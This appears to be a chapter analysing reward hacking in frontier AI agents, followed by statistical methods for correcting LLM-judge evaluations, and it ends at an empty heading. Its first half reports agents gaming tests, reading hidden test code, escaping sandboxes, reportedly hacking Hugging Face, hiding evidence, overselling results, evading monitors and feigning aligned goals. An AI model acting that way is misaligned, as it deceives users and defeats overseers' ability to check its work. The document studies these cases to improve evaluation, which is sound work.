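In its June 2025 post on reward hacking in frontier models, METR checked whether instructions would stop the behaviour. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

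Asking for intended methods seems to have increased reward hacking, but the samples were probably too small to tell. Every figure is a multiple of 5%, which would fit 20 runs per prompt. With 20 runs each, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 70% against 95% about 9% of the time, and more often if that gap was picked because it was the widest in the table. The safer conclusion is that no wording brought the rate near zero.

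METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes two of the cases. An OpenAI agent ignored an instruction to use particular software and added code to erase evidence of how it reached its result. An Anthropic agent exploited a loophole even though its programmer had told it not to cheat.

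METR rated each incident on two scales, described in its *Progress Report* (2026). *Overreach* is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user had authorised. *Deceptiveness* covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it had done. An exploit rate does not distinguish between them, although either can occur without the other. An agent may take a forbidden shortcut and disclose it, or invent a test result while staying within its permissions.

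The 44 incidents came from public documents such as system cards (the reports that companies publish about new models), from private reports by the companies, and from cheating on METR's own tasks. Nobody has published the total number of sessions, so the rate of incidents is unknown. The count also depends on detection and disclosure, so a company that monitors its agents closely and reports what it finds will contribute more incidents than one that doesn't.

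METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" overreached or deceived to complete the task or appear to complete it. The best support for "routinely" comes from METR's own tests, because METR knows how many runs it made. On an early task set, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

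### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

Cheating can also ruin measurements of a model's capabilities. METR (2026) tried to estimate the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, before its release. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR runs the model on software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results.

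METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, using a definition of cheating similar to its 2025 definition of reward hacking. On one task, Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Hidden tests can serve as a gold reward only if the model cannot read them, since otherwise passing them is no stronger evidence than passing visible tests.

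The estimate depended on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Moderate differences in success rate can produce large differences in time horizon, as an invented example shows. A model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 30 hours. It succeeds without cheating in 35, cheats in 25 and fails without cheating in 40. Its success rate is 35% if cheating counts as failure, 47% if those runs are left out (35 of 75), and 60% if cheating counts as success. If the fitted curve drops by ten points with each doubling of task length, these rates correspond to time horizons of about 11, 24 and 60 hours.

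Each treatment makes a different assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would never have succeeded honestly, which is too harsh if it could have solved some of the tasks. Counting it as success assumes the model would always have succeeded. Discarding the runs with cheating assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful because models tend to cheat on tasks they find hard. For Sol, discarding them also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. If METR caught all the cheating, Sol's honest ability lies somewhere between the top and bottom rows, which differ by a factor of more than 20. Any cheating that METR missed inflated all three estimates.

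METR does not treat any of the figures as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable fallback, but the scores came from the developer, and METR can't use the trend to detect a model that departs from it.

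OpenAI had the right to review METR's post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Cheating rates in cyber evaluations

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran each of five frontier models 475 times on tasks that involve finding hidden strings in simulated computer systems. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. All five did, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*:

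| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 independent runs, each rate has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the rates are too imprecise to rank the three OpenAI models. The difference between the top and bottom rows is too large to be due to chance, unless many of the runs repeated the same few tasks. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

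AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating and thinks training matters more. The five models it tested were all near the frontier, so their range of capability is too narrow to test this idea well. The models' cheating rankings also vary with the tasks. Sol stood out for cheating in METR's evaluation, but on AISI's tasks its rate was close to those of two older OpenAI models.

When AISI also asked the models about their conduct, they both described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some admitted the action but presented it as permitted. This weakens METR's 2025 argument that models know they are violating the user's intentions because they disavow the behaviour when asked. The models may have been hiding something or may have read the rules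 differently from AISI.

The models' written reasoning was not a dependable guide either. Some models wrote almost nothing about the step that a reviewer later flagged. Rogero reports that 72% of exploits in Thaman's benchmark, described in the previous section, came with an explicit rationale. A monitor that looked only for such rationales would have missed the other 28%.

In the most serious known case, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked into Hugging Face, a hub for open AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July 2026, as The Indian Express recounts in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

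### What two training runs reinforced

Alibaba's Qwen Team observed reward hacking while training a coding model, Qwen3-Coder-Next. The team plotted the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, against the number of training steps, and compared the curves with and without a blocker against reward hacking. Rogero cites the comparison as evidence that training strengthens cheating when the cheating succeeds.

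Only this kind of comparison can separate progress in programming from progress in finding answers. A repair that an agent copies from the internet passes the tests as well as one it works out, so both raise the unblocked curve. The difference between the curves measures the contribution of copying if the blocker does not hinder honest work and agents do not bypass it. The second condition is doubtful here. When the team blocked certain actions on GitHub, which hosts most of the original software, agents tried other commands to achieve the same result. The blocked curve may therefore still include some copied repairs.

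A learned reward can favour an irrelevant feature, as happened when several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality (*Where the Goblins Came From*, 2026). The reward model gave higher scores to responses that mentioned mischievous creatures than to similar responses that did not. Models trained on those scores mentioned creatures more often, and OpenAI then used their outputs to fine-tune new models.

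The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how powerful such a loop can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of responses mention a goblin and that a mention raises the reward by 2β, where β is the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies the odds of a mention by e², or about 7.4. If each new model starts from the previous one's habits and trains on the same reward, the share of responses with goblins rises as follows:

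| Model | Responses with goblins | KL from its own starting point | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | – | – |
| First generation | 7% | 0.08 nats | 0.08 nats |
| Second generation | 36% | 0.34 nats | 1.0 nats |
| Third generation | 80% | 0.42 nats | 3.2 nats |

Each generation stays within half a nat of its own reference policy, so developers who measured only that distance would see three modest changes. They would see the total drift only by comparing the latest model with the original.

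Goblins are also easy to notice. If the reward model had rewarded something less obvious, such as the flattery that OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-4o missed, the same loop could have continued for longer.

### Coding sessions without a score

Outside training and testing, there is often no score to hack. According to Rogero, the research organisation Transluce therefore looked for two kinds of cheating in transcripts of real coding sessions. *Overselling* is lying about whether a task succeeded, and *monitor evasion* is weakening the processes that review the agent's work. In a collection called SWE-chat, Transluce found high rates of both and judged nearly 2% of the transcripts severe, meaning flagrant or highly consequential.

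This evidence is valuable because the agents were doing real work rather than a test they might recognise. It is weaker evidence of reward hacking in the strict sense, because a transcript does not show what training rewarded. The rate also comes from one collection of sessions, which may not resemble coding work in general.

Low rates are sensitive to false alarms. If an auditor wrongly classified 1% of harmless sessions as severe, false alarms would account for about half of a 2% rate. Missed cases are also common. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it analysed the agents' records with language models similar to the ones involved. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the dominant problem with this analysis was that "it was very credulous", and the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. False alarms raise the measured rate and credulity lowers it,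 but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

### Whether hacking spreads beyond graded tasks

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that cheats on coding tests does anything worse elsewhere. They further trained a pretrained model on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then applied reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from earlier Claude training runs, choosing tasks that a model could pass using at least one known hack. MPost's *Anthropic Study Reveals Claude AI Developing Deceptive Behaviors Without Explicit Training* (2025) describes the results.

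The model learned to hack, as the researchers expected. At the same point, it also showed more behaviour that the training had never rewarded, such as deception and co-operation with imaginary cyberattackers. In one test, the model worked as a coding agent on the research project's own code. In 12% of trials it sabotaged that code in ways that could make reward hacking and other misbehaviour harder to detect. When the researchers asked simple questions such as "What are your goals?", 50% of responses contained reasoning that suggested the model was only pretending to share its developers' aims.

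The researchers supplied the knowledge of the hacks, picked vulnerable tasks and used evaluations designed to provoke extreme behaviour, so these percentages are not estimates for any released Claude model. Ordinary Claude models did not show the extreme behaviour. The experiment shows that hacking can spread under these conditions, but not how often it does in normal training.

The timing suggests that learning to hack caused the other changes, but timing alone could mislead, because everything about a model changes during reinforcement learning. Better evidence comes from an experiment with *inoculation prompting*, in which the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. Rogero reports that this reduced the spread to other behaviour, but adds that nobody understands well why it works and that later research found gaps in it. If reinforcement learning in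 general had caused the misbehaviour, permission to hack should have made little difference. The result also means that an exploit rate alone can't predict wider misbehaviour, since two models can hack equally often and differ in what else they do.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that training with human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. The model would therefore have passed a safety evaluation made up only of chat questions. Tests of whether misbehaviour has spread have to include long tasks with tools, which take more time to run and are harder to judge.

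### Hacking as behaviour and reward as a motive

These measurements do not show why a model hacks. It may have learned particular tricks that happened to earn reward, or it may have learned a more general aim, called *reward-seeking*, of working out what the scorer rewards and providing it. A model can hack without this aim, as the CoastRunners boat did, and a reward-seeking model may never hack if doing the task properly is the surest way to a high score.

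In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, tested whether a model is motivated by reward. They fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 to hold certain assumptions about what users and developers prefer and what the grading algorithm rewards, then observed what it did when the two conflicted. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured what the grader rewards, and did so increasingly as its training progressed.

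Changing a model's beliefs about its grader can show whether those beliefs guide its behaviour. Suppose one copy of a model believes that graders reward short programs and another believes that they reward long ones, while both believe that the user wants readable code. If the model had a fixed habit of writing short programs, both copies would write them. If each copy instead writes programs of the length it believes graders reward, its belief about the grader is guiding what it writes. Counting exploits could not reveal this, because neither copy needs to break a rule.

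The behaviour still does not establish the motive. A model might follow the grader because it treats the grader's preferences as the best evidence of what its developers want. This explanation is less likely when the grader's preferences conflict with the developers' stated wishes, but a model could still consider the grader more reliable than those statements. The finding also concerns a single model, which OpenAI had trained in 2025 or earlier, and fine-tuning beliefs into a model may change it in other ways.

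What an exploit rate predicts depends on whether the model has learned a few tricks or seeks reward. Closing the loopholes those tricks rely on should permanently lower the first kind of model's rate, but a model that seeks reward may look for new loopholes. It may also behave well whenever it expects the scorer to catch cheating, so its measured rate would be low in the tests that are easiest to recognize as tests.

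### Figures in system cards

Companies now report related figures when they release a model. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of published findings, gives Anthropic's results for two models on tasks that cannot be completed honestly:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
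| Using a computer's graphical interface, told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview did better in every row. The coding percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which is consistent with 40 runs each. If so, the gap in the top row is three runs. Opus 4.6 had a higher hacking rate on the interface tasks when it was told not to hack, similar to METR's table, where asking for intended methods also went with a higher rate.

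More recently, Anthropic measured how often its models cross boundaries, which overlaps with reward hacking but is not the same thing. The company gave models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. Most scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%.

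A low cheating rate on one test does not guarantee a low rate on another. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 had the lowest score of any model on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, but still had an 11% probability of cheating. Gray Swan's tracker put the model at 4.1%.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Without the underlying number, readers cannot tell whether Astra's rate is low or just lower than that of Sol, a model known for cheating. OpenAI later revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

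OpenAI reported that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had similar results on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also notes OpenAI's finding that the new model is better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Such monitors could therefore flag the model less often even if its behaviour has not improved.

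Outsiders can check these figures only as far as companies let them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's claims using only the company's document. Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI let researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack into its offices for a few days and let them examine only one week of the two-month episode. In both cases the company decided which evidence the public conclusions would rest on, though this doesn't show that either company hid anything.

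### Models that recognise tests

Recognising a test can raise or lower a model's exploit rate. In March 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing and searched for the answers. Rogero reports two successful attempts and sixteen failures. A model may also behave better because it suspects someone is watching.

The second possibility complicates the good result for Mythos 5.2, because Mythos 5.2 and its sister version Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Let q be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, a its rate of crossing the boundary when it does, and b its rate when it does not. Then

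measured rate = q·a + (1 − q)·b

Suppose the model never crosses the boundary when it suspects a test. A measured rate of 3.1% then implies that its rate when it doesn't suspect a test is 6.2% if it is suspicious half the time, and 31% if it is suspicious nine times out of ten. At 31%, most of the apparent improvement since Mythos 5 would disappear. If suspicion doesn't affect behaviour, the rate is 3.1% in both cases.

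Counting the scenarios in which a model voices suspicion gives only a rough estimate of q, since a model can suspect a test without saying so. Comparing behaviour in runs with and without voiced suspicion is also flawed, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways, such as offering a more obvious way out. A better experiment would use one set of scenarios and vary only how much they resemble a test. Anthropic acknowledges that the models' suspicion makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and study of the models' internal workings.

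When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it found some reassurance in the model's open cheating, because a company that detects and reports such behaviour would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. This reasoning is sound only where developers have trained against the same signs they use for measurement; applied everywhere, it would make every result bad news. METR praised OpenAI for avoiding such training on the model's written reasoning.

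## Estimating true quality from a few gold labels

Developers evaluating a finished model can usually collect thousands of judge verdicts but only a few hundred expert labels. The verdicts are biased, and the labels are too few for a precise estimate. Several statistical methods combine the two. They can use even a poor judge because they estimate its error from the expert labels.

One invented example will do for all of these methods. A model has produced 10,000 responses, and a judge passes 80% of them. Experts have also labelled 200 of the responses, chosen at random. These 200 are the *calibration set*:

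| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 136 | 26 | 162 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 34 | 38 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

On the calibration set, the judge passes 81% of the responses and the experts pass 70%. False passes make up 13% of the set and false failures 2%. The aim is to estimate what share of all such responses the experts would pass, ignoring errors in the experts' own labels.

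The judge's figure of 80% is precise but wrong. Its standard error, the typical error from random sampling, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.004. A 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side, runs from 79% to 81%. More verdicts would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated such intervals and found they almost never contained the true pass rate, except at a few values where false passes and false failures nearly cancelled out.

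The 200 expert labels alone give an estimate of 70%. The standard error of this estimate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 76%.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the judge's average and subtracts its average error on the calibration set. Let P be 1 if the judge passes a response and 0 if it doesn't, and define G in the same way for the experts. Then

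average of G = average of P − average of (P − G)

The average of P requires no expert labels, so we can compute it on the 9,800 unlabelled responses. The judge's pass rate on them is also 0.80 to two decimal places. On the calibration set, the average of P − G is 0.81 − 0.70 = 0.11. The estimate is therefore 0.80 − 0.11 = 0.69.

If the calibration set is a random sample, this estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. The two averages come from separate responses, so their variances add:

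variance = Var(P)/9,800 + Var(P − G)/200

The difference P − G is 1 for 13% of responses, −1 for 2% and 0 for the rest. Its mean is 0.11 and its mean square is 0.15, so its variance is 0.15 − 0.11² = 0.138. The variance of the estimate is 0.00002 + 0.00069, which gives a standard error of about 0.027, compared with 0.032 from the expert labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 300 expert labels, so the judge's verdicts save about 100.

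The method can also give a less precise estimate than the gold labels alone. Suppose the judge were wrong about 30% of responses, with equal numbers of false passes and false failures. Its average would be correct, but P − G would have a variance of 0.30, and the standard error would rise to 0.039.

### Tuning the correction

A later version called PPI++ avoids this by adjusting how much weight the judge gets:

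estimate = average G on the calibration set + λ × (average P on unlabelled responses − average P on the calibration set)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and λ = 0 ignores the judge. The estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen without looking at the labels. If judge verdicts are unlimited, only the calibration set adds variance:

variance = [Var(G) − 2λ·Cov(G, P) + λ²·Var(P)] / 200

This is smallest at λ = Cov(G, P)/Var(P), where it equals Var(G)·(1 − ρ²)/200 and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Tuning therefore multiplies the effective number of gold labels by

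1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example, 68% of the calibration responses pass with both the judge and the experts, so the covariance is 0.68 − 0.70 × 0.81 = 0.113. The variance of P is 0.81 × 0.19 = 0.154, which makes the best λ about 0.73. Then ρ² = 0.113² / (0.21 × 0.154) = 0.395, and the gain is about 1.65. With 9,800 unlabelled responses instead of an unlimited number, the gain is 1.63 and the standard error is 0.025. The estimate is 0.693.

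The value 0.73 is the difference, up to rounding, between two rates: experts pass 84% of the responses that the judge passes and 10.5% of those it fails. Each unlabelled response that the judge passes rather than fails therefore adds 0.73 to the expected number of expert passes. Weighting the two rates by the shares of responses that the judge passes and fails gives the same estimate: 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.105 = 0.693.

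In practice, evaluators have to estimate λ from the calibration labels. This matters little with 200 labels, but with 20 it can remove much of the gain.

### Working back from the judge's error rates

The *Rogan–Gladen correction*, published in 1978 to correct estimates from imperfect diagnostic tests, uses the judge's error rates. Let g be the true pass rate, a the share of good responses that the judge passes, and f the share of bad responses that it passes. The judge's overall pass rate p is then

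p = g·a + (1 − g)·f, and so g = (p − f) / (a − f)

The calibration set gives a = 136/140 = 0.971 and f = 26/60 = 0.433. The estimate is (0.80 − 0.433) / (0.971 − 0.433), or about 0.68.

By the same equation, the judge's bias depends on the model it grades. With these error rates, the judge overrates any model whose true pass rate is below 94% and underrates any model above that. It also makes models look more alike, because a 10-point difference in true pass rate produces only a 5.4-point difference in p.

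The correction is unstable when a − f is small, that is, when the judge passes bad responses almost as often as good ones. If a were 0.90 and f were 0.80, an error of one point in p would move the estimate by ten points, and the estimate could easily fall below 0 or above 1. Even in the main example, if the judge had passed 30 of the 60 bad responses instead of 26, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would fall from 0.68 to 0.64, while the tuned estimate would fall only from 0.69 to 0.68.

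Lee and colleagues propose reducing the uncertainty by choosing how many good and bad responses the calibration set contains. In the example, their rule implies a nearly even split instead of 140 good and 60 bad. This would reduce the standard error from about 0.041 to 0.036, still more than the 0.032 from expert labels alone. The split is also hard to arrange, because nobody knows which responses are good until the experts have labelled them. The rule is most useful to evaluators who already have a stock of labelled responses.

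### How the two approaches compare

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. For pass-or-fail labels, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference has the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve without further assumptions. *Maximum likelihood*, which picks the pass rate and error rates that make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable, achieves the same variance.

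The example shows why Rogan–Gladen does worse. It uses the calibration set to learn the judge's error rates but ignores the fact that the experts passed 70% of that set. With unlimited verdicts, the tuned estimate is a weighted average of the two sources:

tuned estimate = (1 − ρ²) × expert average + ρ² × Rogan–Gladen estimate

Here that is 0.605 × 0.70 + 0.395 × 0.681 = 0.693. The errors in the two sources are uncorrelated in large samples, so the best weights are inversely proportional to their variances. It follows that

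Rogan–Gladen variance = expert-only variance × (1 − ρ²)/ρ²

So Rogan–Gladen beats the expert labels alone only if ρ² is above one half. Lee and colleagues derive an equivalent condition. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad responses must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half the responses are good. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it.

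Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models. Each pair of models had 414 to 494 votes, and the methods could use only a tenth of them as gold labels. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2.

| Method | Average width of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Tuned prediction-powered inference and maximum likelihood | 0.27–0.30 |
| Untuned prediction-powered inference | 0.35–0.44 |
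| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

An interval 0.9 wide rules out almost nothing. The best intervals are also disappointing, because the textbook formula gives a width of roughly 0.25 from about 45 human votes alone. The judges were poor at this task, with a − f between 0.14 and 0.46, so even ideal tuning could have multiplied the effective number of labels by only 1.02 to 1.3. Estimating the correction from so few votes may have lost more precision than the judges added. The experiment is good evidence for the ranking of the methods, but it doesn't show that using these judges was better than using the human votes alone.

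When scores have more than two levels, a single λ may waste information. Responses a judge rates 5 might be much better than those it rates 4, while those rated 3 and 2 are nearly the same in quality. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate the average gold score separately for each rating, or fit a smooth curve. In their simulations, the simpler corrections remained valid but had wider intervals.

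### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

With few labels, evaluators can reduce variance further by accepting some bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood, which fits the pass rate and the judge's error rates together but restricts each error rate to a set range. By default, each range is an interval computed from the calibration set that has a 75% probability of containing the true rate.

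In the invented example, the range for the false-pass rate f is roughly 36% to 51%. Unconstrained maximum likelihood puts f at 42%, and the other error rate also lies within its range, so the constraints leave the estimate at 0.69. They would change it if the verdicts on unlabelled responses pulled either fitted error rate outside its range.

The trade-off is clearer when evaluators fix the error rates at exact values. Under Shen and colleagues' formulas, fixing both rates at their true values would cut the standard error from 0.025 to about 0.007. But if the assumed f were 5 points too high, the estimate would be about 2.7 points too low, and more data would not remove this bias. With a calibration set of 200, fixing f gives a smaller average squared error than leaving it free only if the assumed value is within about 4.5 points of the truth. The calibration set estimates f with a standard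 error of 6 points, so a fixed value would have to come from better evidence, such as a large earlier study of the same judge on similar responses.

Shen and colleagues tested the version with ranges on toxic-comment classification and on the safety of a chatbot's answers. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of unconstrained methods, roughly the improvement expected from 10% more labels. The largest gains came with the fewest labels. The ranges come from the same labels as the estimate, so the theory for fixed values doesn't fully explain these results. A standard error also doesn't include the bias, so it can make a constrained estimate look more reliable than it is.

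### Choosing which responses to label

Evaluators can often estimate the pass rate more precisely with the same number of expert labels by dividing the responses into groups, or *strata*, rather than drawing one random sample from the whole pool. They estimate the pass rate in each group, then average the results, weighting each by the group's share of the pool. The best number of labels for a group is proportional to its share multiplied by the standard deviation of its gold labels.

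Dividing the example by the judge's verdict alone gains almost nothing, because the tuned estimate already uses the verdicts. Suppose, though, that the judge also reports its confidence:

| Judge's verdict | Share of responses | Experts would pass | Labels in proportion to share | Best division of 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident pass | 60% | 95% | 120 | 90 |
| Hesitant pass | 20% | 51% | 40 | 68 |
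| Fail | 20% | 10.5% | 40 | 42 |

Dividing the labels in proportion to each group's share of responses reduces the standard error from 0.025 to 0.022, and the best division reduces it to 0.021. Most of the gain comes from using the judge's confidence rather than from moving labels between groups. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, grouping responses by judge confidence increased the reduction in mean squared error from about 9% to about 23% on toxic comments, and to more than 30% on chatbot safety when labels were scarce.

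*Active labelling* goes further by giving each response its own probability π of receiving a label. It is the subject of a growing literature that includes *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) and *Pro-Active Inference* (2026). Let m be the predicted chance that experts would pass a response, given the judge's verdict and anything else known about it. The formula that Chen and colleagues give for judges whose error rates vary between responses leads to this estimate:

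estimate = average over all responses of [m + (1/π if labelled, otherwise 0) × (G − m)]

Dividing by π cancels the effect of choosing some responses more often than others, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are poor. However, labels on responses that were unlikely to be chosen count heavily. If a response had a 1% chance of receiving a label and m was 0.95, an expert's rejection would lower the estimate for all 10,000 responses by about one percentage point.

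This is a particular concern with reward hacking, because the judge confidently passes responses that contain a good exploit. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 responses contain one. Labelling 200 responses at random would catch six of them on average and miss them all only 0.2% of the time. If active labelling gave each confidently passed response a 0.5% chance of being labelled, it would miss all 300 about 22% of the time. Setting a minimum labelling probability for every response limits this risk.

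### Estimating quality by topic or difficulty

An overall pass rate can hide a model's weakness on hard questions, but dividing 200 labels among several levels of difficulty leaves few for each. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the tuned correction to this problem. At each level, the method adjusts the average gold label for chance differences between the labelled responses and all the responses at that level. It measures these differences using several inexpensive signals: judge scores, comparisons with other models, the model's stated confidence, and disagreement between differently worded judge prompts. The weight of each signal can vary with difficulty, so a judge that is useful on easy problems can count for less on hard ones.

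If a share s of responses has gold labels, the ideal gain at a given level is

1 / (1 − (1 − s)·R²)

R² is the share of the variation in gold labels that the signals explain at that level. The method measures each signal relative to its average at that level, so a signal that is always 20 points too high causes no bias.

Across eight benchmarks and three fairly weak models, the method was on average 5.5 times as efficient as using gold labels alone, measured by mean squared error. The best competing method was 2.6 times as efficient. The figure was 1.6 with one set of weights for all levels, and 1.05 with local weights but only the main judge score.

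The figure of 5.5 describes how well the method reproduced results on a fixed set of 500 questions, not how well it predicted performance on new ones. With 200 of the 500 questions labelled, the formula limits the gain for new questions to 1/0.4, or 2.5, even with perfect signals. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was also much stronger than the models it graded.

### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

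The judge's accuracy relative to the model it grades limits how many gold labels its verdicts can replace. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

A short calculation explains the limit for pass-or-fail verdicts. The squared correlation can be written as a product:

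ρ² = [share bad among judge's fails − share bad among judge's passes] × [share failed among bad responses − share failed among good ones]

Suppose 10 of every 100 responses are bad and the judge gives at least 10 wrong verdicts. If it catches 7 of the bad responses, it misses 3, so at least 7 of its errors must be good responses that it marked as bad. So at most half of the responses it marks as bad are actually bad. This limit holds however many bad responses it catches, so the first bracket cannot exceed one half. The second cannot exceed 1. If the judge's verdicts correlate positively with the experts', ρ² is therefore at most one half and the gain 1/(1 − ρ²) is at most 2.

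In the main example, the model fails 30% of the time and the judge errs on 15% of responses, so the limit does not apply. The gain is still only 1.65, because the judge misses 26 of the 60 bad responses. If the model improves while the judge's error rates a and f stay the same, the gain falls to 1.53 when 90% of responses are good and to 1.25 when 97% are, at which point the judge makes more errors than the model.

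Developers at the frontier usually want to evaluate a model that may be better than any available judge, and such a judge can give better models lower scores. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and evaluators use its answers as the key. Models A and B both get those questions right, and their overall accuracies are 85% and 90%. Model A disagrees with the judge on 5% of questions and model B on 10%, so the better model gets the lower score. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking reverses completely whenever every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does.

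High agreement between a judge and the experts does not prevent such errors. If they agree on a share r of responses, the judge's average can be wrong by up to 1 − r in either direction. In the example, agreement is 85% and the judge's average is 11 points too high. Dorner and colleagues calculate that, without further assumptions, ranking models that differ by a point or two would require more than 99% agreement for every model. In their experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, using a judge rarely cut the number of gold labels needed by more than half, and did so only when state-of-the-art models judged much weaker ones.

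The limit depends on how accurately the judge grades, and grading can be easier than answering. A judge with a reference solution may recognise errors in work it could not have produced. Developers can therefore avoid the limit by giving the judge better information, even if no stronger model exists. But the limit does apply to a monitor looking for rare exploits in a weak model. If 3% of runs contain an exploit and the monitor misclassifies 5% of runs, then by the same argument, using the monitor can at most halve the number of gold labels needed.

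### When labelled and unlabelled responses differ

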